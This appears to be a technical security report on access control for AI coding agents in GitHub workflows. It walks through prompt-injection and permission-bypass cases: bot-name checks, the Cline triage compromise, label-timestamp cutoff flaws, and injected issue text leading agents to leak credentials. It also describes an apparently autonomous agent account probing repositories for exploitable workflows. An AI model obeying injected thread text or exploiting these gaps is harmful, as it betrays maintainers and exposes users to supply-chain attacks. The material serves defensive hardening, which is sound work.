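Anthropic's example workflow starts a runner when a new comment contains "@claude". This is mention gating, which any stranger can satisfy. The action then checks whether the commenter has write access to the repository before it starts Claude.

By default, the action obtains a second, more powerful token by proving to Anthropic's server which workflow it is running in. This token belongs to the Claude GitHub App, which an administrator installed during setup. It allows changes to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files, so a person who gains control of a run may be able to take over the project.

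The action has two modes. In interactive mode, called tag mode in RyotaK's account of the action, Claude starts only when someone mentions it. In automation mode, or agent mode, the workflow file contains a fixed prompt, and Claude starts on any event the file specifies, such as a new issue, without anyone having to mention it.

### GitHub's roles as an allowlist

GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* describes five roles, each with the powers of the one before it and some more:

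| Role | What a person can do | Can start Claude by default |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open issues, comment, propose changes | No |
| Triage | Label, close and assign issues, hide comments | No |
| Write | Push code, merge pull requests, edit other people's comments, run and change workflows | Yes |
| Maintain | Push to protected branches, change some settings | Yes |
| Admin | Decide who has access, delete the repository | Yes |

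On a public repository, people with no role at all can do roughly what the read role allows.

Write access is a sensible requirement for starting a coding agent. People who have it can already push code and edit workflows, and a workflow can use most of the secrets that the agent's run receives. Commanding the agent therefore gives them little new power, which largely removes the confused deputy problem.

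When an administrator removes a developer from the repository, the developer also loses the ability to command the agent, whereas an OpenClaw operator has to remember to delete the contractor's ID separately.

The drawback is that GitHub designed these roles for people who work on code, so a volunteer with the triage role can label issues by hand but cannot ask Claude to label them.

### The app that passed as a trusted user

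Until January 2026, the action's check for write access had an exception that let people without that access pass. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, describes how he found the flaw, which he reported to Anthropic on January 12.

Programs can act on GitHub under their own identity, called a GitHub App, and GitHub adds "[bot]" to the end of these accounts' names. The action's function accepted any account whose name ended in "[bot]" without checking its permissions. For every other account, it looked up the permission level on GitHub and accepted only write or admin.

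Anyone can register an app, and an app can open issues and pull requests on any public repository, even if the owner hasn't installed it. The ending correctly showed that the sender was an app, but not whose app it was. The exception would have been reasonable if an administrator had to install an app before it could reach a repository.

Interactive mode had a second check, which asked GitHub whether the account belonged to a human user. Automation mode lacked it, so the result depended on the mode:

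| Who opens the issue | Interactive mode | Automation mode before the fix | Automation mode after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer with write access | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| A stranger's personal account | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| A stranger's app | Refused | **Accepted** | Refused |

Anthropic fixed the flaw on January 16 by running the human check in automation mode too. According to a comment in the repaired code, the check is meant to prevent loops in which bots keep triggering each other. If that was its original purpose, it protected interactive mode from strangers' apps partly by luck, which would help explain why nobody noticed that automation mode lacked the same protection.

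According to a November 2025 copy of Anthropic's security page for the action, apps and bots could not trigger it by default, but this was untrue in automation mode when RyotaK reported the flaw in January.

RyotaK showed that an outsider who got past the check could obtain the Claude app's token. Anthropic's repository for the action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have changed the action's code and thereby reached the projects that use it. He tested this only on his own repositories, and The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used the method against a live target.

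Anthropic made further security changes from February to April. It turned off a publicly visible summary of each run, tightened the command that Claude uses to read issues, removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude starts, and made the action ignore text edited after the trigger. According to RyotaK, version 1.0.94 contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0 and paid him $3,800, plus $1,000 for finding ways around the fixes.

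Microsoft then found that Claude's file-reading tool lacked the shell's isolation and could read secrets that the shell could not. Anthropic mitigated this on May 5 in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, the agent that the action runs.

An operator can still recreate the January flaw with the `allowed_bots` setting. Anthropic's security page warns that the action does not check the repository permissions of bots on this list. If the operator enters an asterisk, any app, no matter who registered it, can start a run on a public repository whose workflow responds to issues or comments. An operator who needs a particular bot, such as one that updates dependencies, should list only that bot.

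Anthropic also publishes a simpler package, `claude-code-base-action`, which does not check the sender's permissions. A developer who switches to it has to write those checks.

### Why issue triage needs an open door

Issue triage means sorting new reports, for example by labelling them and spotting duplicates. It is an obvious job for an agent. Google's developers automated it to keep up with user requests, according to Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate*. But most people who report bugs are outsiders, so an agent that starts only for people with write access will ignore most of the reports it is supposed to sort.

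Anthropic's action therefore has a setting, `allowed_non_write_users`, that admits people without write access. The operator can list usernames or enter an asterisk, which admits everyone on GitHub. A list of usernames would suit the volunteer with the triage role, but a GitHub username can pass to another person, as could the Telegram usernames on OpenClaw's old allowlist.

Anthropic's security page calls the setting "a significant security risk" and reserves it for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as a labelling workflow that can write only to issues.

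However, Anthropic's own sample triage workflow used the asterisk, and a note next to it said the setting was required if users without write access create issues. The note was accurate, but it gave a developer in a hurry no reason to reconsider the setting. RyotaK reports that many repositories got the configuration from this file.

He also disputes that the recommended use was safe. Permission to write to issues includes permission to edit and delete other people's issues. The run also has access to the key for the model, and at the time it published a summary anyone could read. He advises against using the setting at all, noting that he has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system.

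Anthropic kept the setting but added a warning to the pull request process. *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) describes a check, added on February 24, that asks for a security review whenever a pull request adds or changes the setting. A warning there is better than one on a separate page because it appears while somebody is making the decision. But a workflow covers only the repository that contains it, so projects that had already copied the sample would not have received the warning.

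### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that had recently reached five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a triage workflow that used Anthropic's action with the asterisk and gave Claude a shell. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The workflow roughly met Anthropic's condition about permissions. Its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. But all workflows on the project's main branch shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs. Cline's nightly release workflow used files from that cache and held the credentials for publishing the product. Someone who could run commands in the triage job could therefore tamper with the release job and steal those credentials, regardless of the triage token's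 permissions.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and reported it privately on January 1. In *Clinejection* (2026), he writes that he sent two more emails and a message to Cline's chief executive but got no substantive answer to them. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

Cline's staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On February 10, an anonymous person wrote to Khan, claiming to have Cline credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced everything.

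At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only functional change was an instruction to install OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

The security company StepSecurity estimated that there were roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline's code editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected. Cline compared its published releases with its source code back to December 21 and found no other unauthorized version.

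The harm was small because whoever held the token chose a harmless payload. The same token could have delivered malware to everyone who installed the update.

The thief may have come in through the triage workflow, but this is not certain. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release between January 31 and February 3, and considered the triage workflow the most obvious route, though unproven. Cline's post-mortem attributes the theft to that workflow's flaw but does not identify the GitHub issue that started it.

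Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm with a short-lived proof of identity for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. After revoking a credential, staff test whether it still works.

Preventing outsiders from triggering the triage agent would have stopped the attack Khan described, but it would have made the agent nearly useless. Khan suggested the smaller change of removing the agent's shell and file-writing tools. Without them, the agent could still have read and sorted reports from strangers.

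### Comment commands that never checked the commenter

Some GitHub comments start ordinary scripts without a model. A maintainer might type "/format" on a pull request to have a workflow tidy the code. These comments resemble Hubot commands, which Hubot accepted from anyone in the chat room, except that anyone on GitHub can comment on a public repository.

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began looking for workflows that strangers could exploit. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) reports that the attacker used OpenClaw. The monitoring company Datadog was one of the targets. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Datadog security staff Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper (2026) counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between February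 27 and March 2.

Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, an account from StepSecurity, describes three projects in which a comment from the attacker started a privileged workflow:

| Project | Comment command | Evidence that the attacker's code ran |
|---|---|---|
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | `/version minor` | The log shows that the altered script ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | `/format` | A step that should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes |
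| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | `/sync-metadata` | Datadog confirmed it |

Akri's workflow checked that the comment was on a pull request and contained "/version", but it did not check who had written the comment. It then ran the pull request's copy of a script, which the attacker had altered. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an Open Source Security Foundation advisory, also documents the attack and lists missing authorization checks among the weaknesses the attacker looked for in the campaign.

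At Datadog, the attacker pushed one harmless commit to a side branch. Datadog's rules for all its repositories protected the main branch and the release tags, and the workflow had no critical secrets to steal. Datadog merged a fix about eleven hours after the first malicious pull request. According to Sharma, the fix restricted the command to the organization's owners and members and corrected the unsafe handling of file names that had let the attacker's code run.

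Checking the commenter would not have stopped the whole campaign. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner, where the attacker deleted years of releases. The exploited Trivy workflow started automatically when someone opened a pull request, so there was no comment to check. Sharma gives the number of compromised projects as four, five and six in different places, so the campaign's success rate is unclear.

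The account also tried Datadog's triage workflow and a code reviewer in a project called ambient-code, both of which let outsiders start Claude. Claude recognized the manipulation and refused each time. In Khan's tests on a copy of Cline's workflow, Claude had complied every time. The attempts used different wording and involved at least two models, so the refusals are weak evidence that the next open workflow will be safe. The ambient-code reviewer also had very few tools, which would have limited the damage if Claude had complied.

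Sharma partly blames ambient-code's configuration on a failure to heed the documentation, and says no official example used the setting that admits everyone. However, the triage sample that RyotaK reproduces did use it.

### Membership is not write access

Robinson recommends checking the commenter's association with the project. GitHub includes this association with every comment, as a value such as OWNER, MEMBER or COLLABORATOR. The check is easy to add because a workflow can read the value without a separate lookup.

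The label does not show whether someone has write access. A member of the organization that owns the repository may have only read access to it, and an outside collaborator may have only the triage role, which does not include write access. In a project with five developers, checking the label and checking write access probably admit the same people, but in a company with thousands of employees they may not.

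OpenWrt, a project that makes router software, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review*. A note in the file says that only users with write access can run the command, but the condition below it checks whether the user is an owner, member or collaborator, which doesn't guarantee write access. The Claude action may catch the difference with its own check, but a workflow that runs an ordinary script would have no second check.

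### How Copilot and Gemini decide

Only users with write access can start GitHub's own coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent. GitHub hides other users' comments from the agent and prevents the person who asked it for a pull request from approving that pull request.

Copilot can also follow standing instructions, called automations. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) announced on August 3 that a comment containing a chosen text can start one. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, they ignore events from users without write access by default. A repository setting, named in GitHub's instructions for creating automations, lifts this restriction. Since automations are available only in private and internal repositories, lifting it admits only people who can already see the code, such as colleagues with the read role. This limit on availability also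 prevents open-source projects from using automations to sort their public issues.

Anyone with write access can create an automation. Administrators cannot see other people's automations, only the sessions they start, so they may learn of a badly chosen automation only after it has run.

Google's Gemini CLI action leaves more to the repository's owner. Google supplies a dispatch workflow that decides how to handle each event. Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, uses a copy that acts on a comment only if it mentions `@gemini-cli` and comes from an owner, member or collaborator. It ignores pull requests from forks. Google's instructions for the action give the same rule for comments that request a review.

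| | Claude Code action | Copilot cloud agent | Gemini CLI action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it with a comment | Humans with write access | Users with write access | Owners, members and collaborators |
| How an operator admits others | Lists usernames or enters an asterisk | Changes a setting, for automations only | Edits the workflow file |
| Where the check runs | In the action's code | In GitHub's service | In each repository's workflow file |

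The last row determines how a repair spreads. GitHub can correct a faulty check for every Copilot user at once. Anthropic can correct the action, but a project that has pinned its workflow to an exact version must update that version to get the correction. Robinson recommends pinning because it protects against tampering. If the faulty check is in a copied workflow file, each project's maintainers must repair their own copy.

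Maintainers can also add the author check to one workflow file and forget another. A Google project had the check in its dispatch workflow but not in three other workflows, which ran AI agents and had access to sensitive credentials. Any GitHub user could trigger those three. In June 2026, a contributor proposed adding author checks to them (DevVaibhav07, 2026).

Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* tells owners to determine whether each workflow handles trusted or untrusted data. This is the right distinction to make, but an owner who gets it wrong has no default like Copilot's as a backup. For an agent that can change code, Copilot's rule is the better starting point because it checks for the permission that matters and doesn't depend on a copied file.

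### Sorting strangers' reports with little power

A public project that wants automatic triage still has to let strangers start a workflow. Microsoft recommends that a workflow never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out, but Cline's workflow had all three.

Hamsen and colleagues publish a sample workflow that sorts pull requests by title. It divides the job into steps:

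1. Ordinary code writes the title to a file.
2. Claude may read only that file, and may write its answer only to one other file.
3. Ordinary code checks that the answer is one of three permitted categories, and stops if it is not.
4. A separate step receives the workflow's GitHub token and applies the label.

If a stranger's pull request title completely misled Claude but the limits on its tools held, the pull request would get the wrong label. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, describes a similar setup for new issues, in which the AI job has no write permission and a separate mechanism posts its comments.

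The Datadog sample needs changes before a project can use it for reports from outsiders. It does not set `allowed_non_write_users`, so the action would refuse outsiders by default. It also passes no GitHub token to the Claude step, so the action obtains the Claude app's token, which is much more powerful. The `allowed_non_write_users` setting works only if the operator supplies a token. That token should be the workflow's own, limited to the permissions the task needs.

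The Claude step still needs the model's API key, and every report from a stranger is charged to that key. The operator should give triage a separate key with a spending limit, so that someone who opens a thousand issues overnight cannot run up an unlimited bill.

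## GitHub threads that put strangers' text into an authorized run

A maintainer who starts a coding agent on a bug report usually wants it to read what other people wrote there, but the reporter and all the commenters may be strangers. Checking the maintainer's write access confirms that an authorized person started the run, but the agent still reads everyone's text while acting with the maintainer's authority.

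A maintainer can start such a run by applying a label. OCDevel's *Label-Driven Runs* (2026), a tutorial on doing this with the Claude Code GitHub Action, warns that the label controls who can start the agent, not who wrote the issue. Reading the thread before applying the label helps only if the agent reads the same text as the maintainer.

### A cutoff at the time of the trigger

The action fetches comments from GitHub after the job has started, and by then someone may have added a comment or edited an old one. Anthropic added a cutoff to the action's interactive mode in version 1.0.3, according to release notes reproduced by NewReleases. A copy of the *Claude Code Action* repository describes the change as a way to prevent injection through edits made after the trigger.

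If *T* is the time of the event that started the run, the action should admit a comment only if

time of creation ≤ *T*, and time of last edit ≤ *T*.

When someone starts Claude with a comment, the action can take *T* from the comment's time in the webhook. For a label, the action looked up the time in the issue's history.

That lookup contained a flaw, which the security company CodeAnt AI reported to Anthropic on August 5, 2026. Jha describes the flaw in version 1.0.185 in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*. The action correctly checked the write access of the person who had applied the label. It then used the time of the newest event in the issue's history that added a label of that name, without checking that this event had started the run or that the same person had caused it.

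Jha's test used this timeline, with a collaborator whose triage role allows labelling but not starting Claude:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:59 | The maintainer's task is already in the issue |
| 10:01 | The maintainer applies the label "claude", which starts an authorized run |
| 10:02 | A collaborator with the triage role posts a comment |
| 10:03 | The same collaborator removes the label and applies it again |

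The correct cutoff was 10:01, which excludes the comment. But the newest matching event was from 10:03, so the action used that time and treated the comment as if it predated the trigger. The collaborator lacked write access, so the action would have refused to start a run from the 10:03 label. The label instead let the comment into the maintainer's run, which could edit files, commit the changes and push them to the repository.

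The action applied one cutoff to the whole thread, so anything a stranger posted between 10:01 and 10:03 would presumably have entered the run too.

### What CodeAnt AI tested

Jha describes two tests. One ran the action's own code for the permission check, the time lookup and the prompt against simulated GitHub responses. The other ran the action's bundled copy of Claude Code with its real tool settings, fake credentials and a local repository. The maintainer's request was to copy the latest release-approval value from the thread into a file, then commit and push it. The late comment contained only a release-approval value and no instructions to the model.

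| Case | Permission check | Cutoff | Late comment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The triage collaborator tries to start a run | Refused | None | Not read | Nothing written |
| Only the maintainer applies the label | Passed | 10:01 | Excluded | No file |
| The collaborator later applies a different label | Passed | 10:01 | Excluded | No file |
| The collaborator later applies the same label | Passed | 10:03 | Included | File committed and pushed |
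| The same, but the lookup accepts only the maintainer's events | Passed | 10:01 | Excluded | No file |

The case with the late comment and the case without it each gave the same result in three consecutive runs. Using a different label had no effect and matching the person removed the problem, so the controls are good evidence of the cause.

These tests are weaker evidence about how a live model would behave. Jha describes the model in them as a "fixture" on the same machine, which suggests that it was a stand-in giving prepared answers. The tests show that the action would pass on the comment and allow the write, but they don't measure how often Claude would use the value. The task was also unusually easy to influence, because it told the agent to take a value from the thread. A late comment would have much less effect on a request to correct a spelling mistake.

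Anthropic validated the report on August 13 and rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10, or "high", under CVSS 4.0. Jha explains that it was not rated critical because the repository has to start Claude by label, the attacker needs the triage role and has to act before the job fetches the thread, and the task has to depend on the added text. Jha also doesn't claim that every added value leads to running the attacker's code.

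If the collaborator had posted the same comment at 10:00, the action would have included it by design. The cutoff therefore protects only maintainers who read the comments before applying the label, and the flaw took that protection away.

### The authorized event should set the cutoff

Like Jha, Sood concludes from the case in *Claude Code Action Bug*, CodeAnt AI's companion post, that the event authorized to start the run must also define which text the run may read. "The newest event with this label" may match a different event, because anyone who can manage labels can create another one.

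Anthropic had already applied the rule to issue titles. According to its *Releases*, version 1.0.29 began taking the title from the original webhook instead of fetching it later, so someone who edited the title in the meantime could no longer change what Claude read.

For labels, Jha and Sood recommend identifying the exact event by its ID, if GitHub supplies one with the webhook. If the action has to search the history, it should accept only events by the person who passed the permission check, ignore events that occurred after it received the webhook, and stop if several events still match. If it checked only the person, and the maintainer applied the label at 10:01 and again at 10:05, the first run could use the 10:05 time.

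Neither post names a fixed version. On August 24, the report was still private on the platform where CodeAnt AI had filed it, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a fix since. Anthropic's current documentation for the action describes the checks on who can start a run but doesn't mention the label flaw. Operators therefore can't assume that a newer version fixes it.

Jha suggests limiting the trigger label to people with write access until there is a confirmed fix. That may be awkward because the triage role exists largely to let volunteers manage labels. It is easier to have maintainers start Claude with a comment, and the comment's webhook already contains the right time.

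### Edits to a trusted person's issue

An earlier flaw let someone change what a trusted person had posted. RyotaK found it while investigating the permission check that accepted any GitHub App.

Suppose a maintainer opens an issue that mentions Claude. The action checks the maintainer's write access and starts a run. If someone edits the issue before the action fetches it, Claude reads the new text, even though the action checked only the person who opened the issue.

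Most outsiders cannot edit a maintainer's issue. But a project's automatic triage workflow often had a token with permission to do so, and some projects let anyone on GitHub start that workflow. RyotaK showed that an outsider could obtain the token from the triage run and use it to edit an issue meant for the more powerful agent. Someone who reviewed either workflow alone might have found it acceptable.

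Anthropic fixed this by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. The fix slightly inconveniences honest users, because the agent may ignore text in which a maintainer corrects a typo just after calling Claude.

A run can also load a stranger's files as its own settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* describes a flaw that arose when a privileged user or an automatic trigger started Claude on an outsider's pull request. The run could take Claude's configuration from the pull request, which let the outsider run code on the machine and steal its secrets. In version 1.0.74, Anthropic began restoring the configuration from the project's own branch before starting Claude. Anthropic's security page also advises operators to put a pull request's files in a subfolder rather than the folder where Claude starts.

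Comments, titles, configuration files and issue text each needed a separate fix. According to OCDevel, Anthropic released another change in June 2026 to apply the cutoff to pull request reviews and comments on individual lines of code, although its original filter already included a function for reviews. Given this record, operators should expect further gaps.

The cutoff also applies only to text that the action puts in the prompt. In the triage workflow RyotaK examined, the prompt gave Claude an issue number and told it to fetch the issue with a tool. Text fetched this way would presumably be the current version, regardless of the cutoff. A developer who wants a fixed snapshot has to apply the same cutoff to the tools or leave out the ones that read live threads.

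### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack method called "Comment and Control", which he developed with help from the Johns Hopkins researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against agents from three vendors. In each case, an outsider's text in an issue, a comment or a pull request title led the agent to expose credentials through GitHub itself, for example in a public comment or a log.

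The text was in place before the agent read it, so a perfect cutoff would not have helped. The workflow started automatically with Anthropic's and Google's agents, but somebody had to assign the issue to Copilot first. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains that the harmful part of that issue was invisible to people viewing it on GitHub. A developer could read the whole visible issue, find nothing wrong and assign it to Copilot.

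All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid for them, but their repairs were limited:

| Agent | Payment | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one tool and expanded the security documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | Classified the problem as a known limitation of the architecture |

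Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's change left the agent with the same tools, and that Anthropic should have granted only the tools a security review needs instead of removing one tool. He thinks the attack still works in principle, but he was judging from the design and had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

His criticism of Google's repair is the stronger of the two. The repair adds instructions for the model to resist such attacks, but the attack worked by persuading the model. Blocking one tool is at least enforced in code, though it protects the operator only if no remaining tool can do the same thing.

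According to The Next Web, Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 but published no advisory and assigned no CVE number. Teams that wait for such notices before updating would have received none.

GitHub's agent had the most protection, but Guan bypassed all three safeguards that GitHub had added around the model. His own account, which ThreatCluster reposted, lists them as filtering secrets from the environment, scanning output for credentials, and restricting network access.

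### What later research added

In June, Microsoft described a flaw in Claude's file-reading tool that exposed the key used to access the model. The action had removed secrets from the sandbox for shell commands, but the file-reading tool ran inside the main program, where the key was still available. GitHub's scanner looks for credentials in known formats, and it missed the key because the model had altered it slightly before writing it out.

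Anthropic's repair makes the tool refuse certain system files. That closes the reported route, but the tool apparently still runs in the same place.

The sandbox's removal of secrets may not cover every run that reads a stranger's text. According to both Microsoft and Anthropic's security page, removal is automatic when a workflow admits people without write access. A run that a maintainer starts on a stranger's issue reads the same kind of text but does not meet that condition, so operators should check whether the protection is on for those runs too.

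Microsoft's researchers began this work after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. One involved a copy of a large documentation project, where an agent could search and read files and open pull requests. Someone used an issue to make the agent propose a page containing code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The agent needed no shell or stolen credential, and merging the pull request was the only step left before the page reached the website. Microsoft believes the person was testing the method on the copy before using it elsewhere.

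In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented related flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at Black Hat. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged had stolen secrets from the vendors' own repositories, which used the default configurations. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single GitHub issue from an outsider was enough to compromise an automated workflow.

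This extends the problem to a fourth vendor, OpenAI. It also weakens the explanation that customers simply ignored the instructions, because the vendors' own developers set up these repositories.

SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a later flaw in Claude Code, in which an attacker could get data out by encoding it in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Network rules that allow a whole site also allow any pages an attacker controls there. An operator who restricts an agent's network access should therefore check who can receive data at each permitted address.

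### OpenClaw's setting for quoted and older messages

Chat agents have the same problem when an allowed sender replies to a stranger's message or asks about an earlier discussion. OpenClaw's setting for this surrounding text, `contextVisibility`, has three values:

| Value | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| `all` (default) | Quoted messages and thread history from everyone |
| `allowlist` | Only text from senders who pass the current allowlist checks |
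| `allowlist_quote` | The same, plus one message that the sender explicitly quoted |

The operator can choose a value for each platform or conversation. The third value is a sensible compromise for a team. If Priya quotes a customer's complaint and asks the agent to answer it, the agent needs to see that complaint, but not everything else the customer wrote.

As with reports of prompt injection, OpenClaw's maintainers do not count a report as a bypass if it shows only that the model can read messages from unlisted people. Unless the report also shows that someone got past a security boundary, they class it as a suggestion for hardening, because the operator can change the setting.

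Anthropic's high rating for the label flaw may be consistent with this view, even though that flaw also only let text through. OpenClaw's default openly admits everyone's text, whereas the action was supposed to exclude comments posted after the trigger. Its failure to do so is at least arguably a broken boundary by OpenClaw's standard.

Anthropic's action has a filter like OpenClaw's, `include_comments_by_actor`, which lists the people whose comments Claude may read. By default, Claude may read everyone's comments. If an operator had listed only the maintainers, the filter should have excluded the triage collaborator's comment even with the wrong cutoff. However, the list identifies people by username, and a username can later belong to someone else. The security page also describes the setting as a filter for comments, so an operator shouldn't rely on it to remove the text of the issue.

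### Filtering the text or limiting the run

Filtering comments by author withholds information from the agent. In a public project, the person who can describe a bug is often a stranger, and the best clue may be in another stranger's comment. An agent that reads only the maintainers' comments is safer but may fix the wrong problem.

Filters for suspicious content avoid this loss, but they have to recognize each trick. Anthropic's action removes invisible characters and several kinds of hidden text. On the action's security page, Anthropic warns that people may find new ways around this and recommends that maintainers read the raw text of outsiders' contributions before Claude does. Few people will do that for every issue. Visible text can also mislead a model, as the plain value in CodeAnt AI's test would have done.

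Operators can limit what a run is able to do, on the assumption that some harmful text will get through. Pigweed, an open-source project for software on small devices, gives Claude no shell in one of its workflows because maintainers can call Claude on an outsider's pull request. Anthropic's GitHub action now starts without shell or GitHub access when it runs in automation mode with a plain-text prompt, and the operator has to grant each tool.

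The run's credentials should also be restricted. The official Claude app serves several products, so an administrator who installs it has to accept permissions the action does not use, such as write access to repository hooks. Anthropic's documentation explains how to register a custom app with only the three permissions the action needs. For workflows open to outsiders, the security page advises against using a personal access token. That token stays the same between runs, so an attacker could recover it a piece at a time.

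A workflow can also check the agent's output before anything leaves the run. GitHub's design for agentic workflows does this with ordinary code, which can, for instance, limit the number of pull requests or remove credentials. GitHub acknowledges that these checks do not make up for overly broad permissions.

The cases respond differently to these measures:

| Case | Correct cutoff | Comments from maintainers only | No shell and no valuable secrets |
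|---|---|---|---|
| Late comment admitted by a second label | Stops it | Stops it | Doesn't stop the false value |
| Maintainer's issue edited after the trigger | Stops it | Doesn't help | Limits the damage |
| Stranger's issue that a maintainer assigns to the agent | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Limits the damage |

Limits on tools and secrets should come first because they still work when a filter misses something, and the action's filters have needed many repairs. A token that the run never receives cannot leak from it, whatever the model reads. Such limits also suit most projects, where a maintainer wants help with a report that an outsider wrote.

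Limits alone can't protect a run whose purpose is to change code. The run in CodeAnt AI's test needed permission to commit and push, and it used that permission as the maintainer had asked, but with someone else's value. For such a run, the cutoff has to be right, and a person should review the result before anything else uses it. Claude's default helps because it puts changes on a new branch and leaves a person to open the pull request. However, Jha warns that some projects have automation that acts on new commits or branches without waiting for a review.

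A maintainer can also write the task so that it depends less on the thread. Important information, such as a release approval, belongs in the maintainer's own instruction or in a file that only maintainers can change. Ordinary code can read it there, so the agent doesn't have to find the latest value among the comments.
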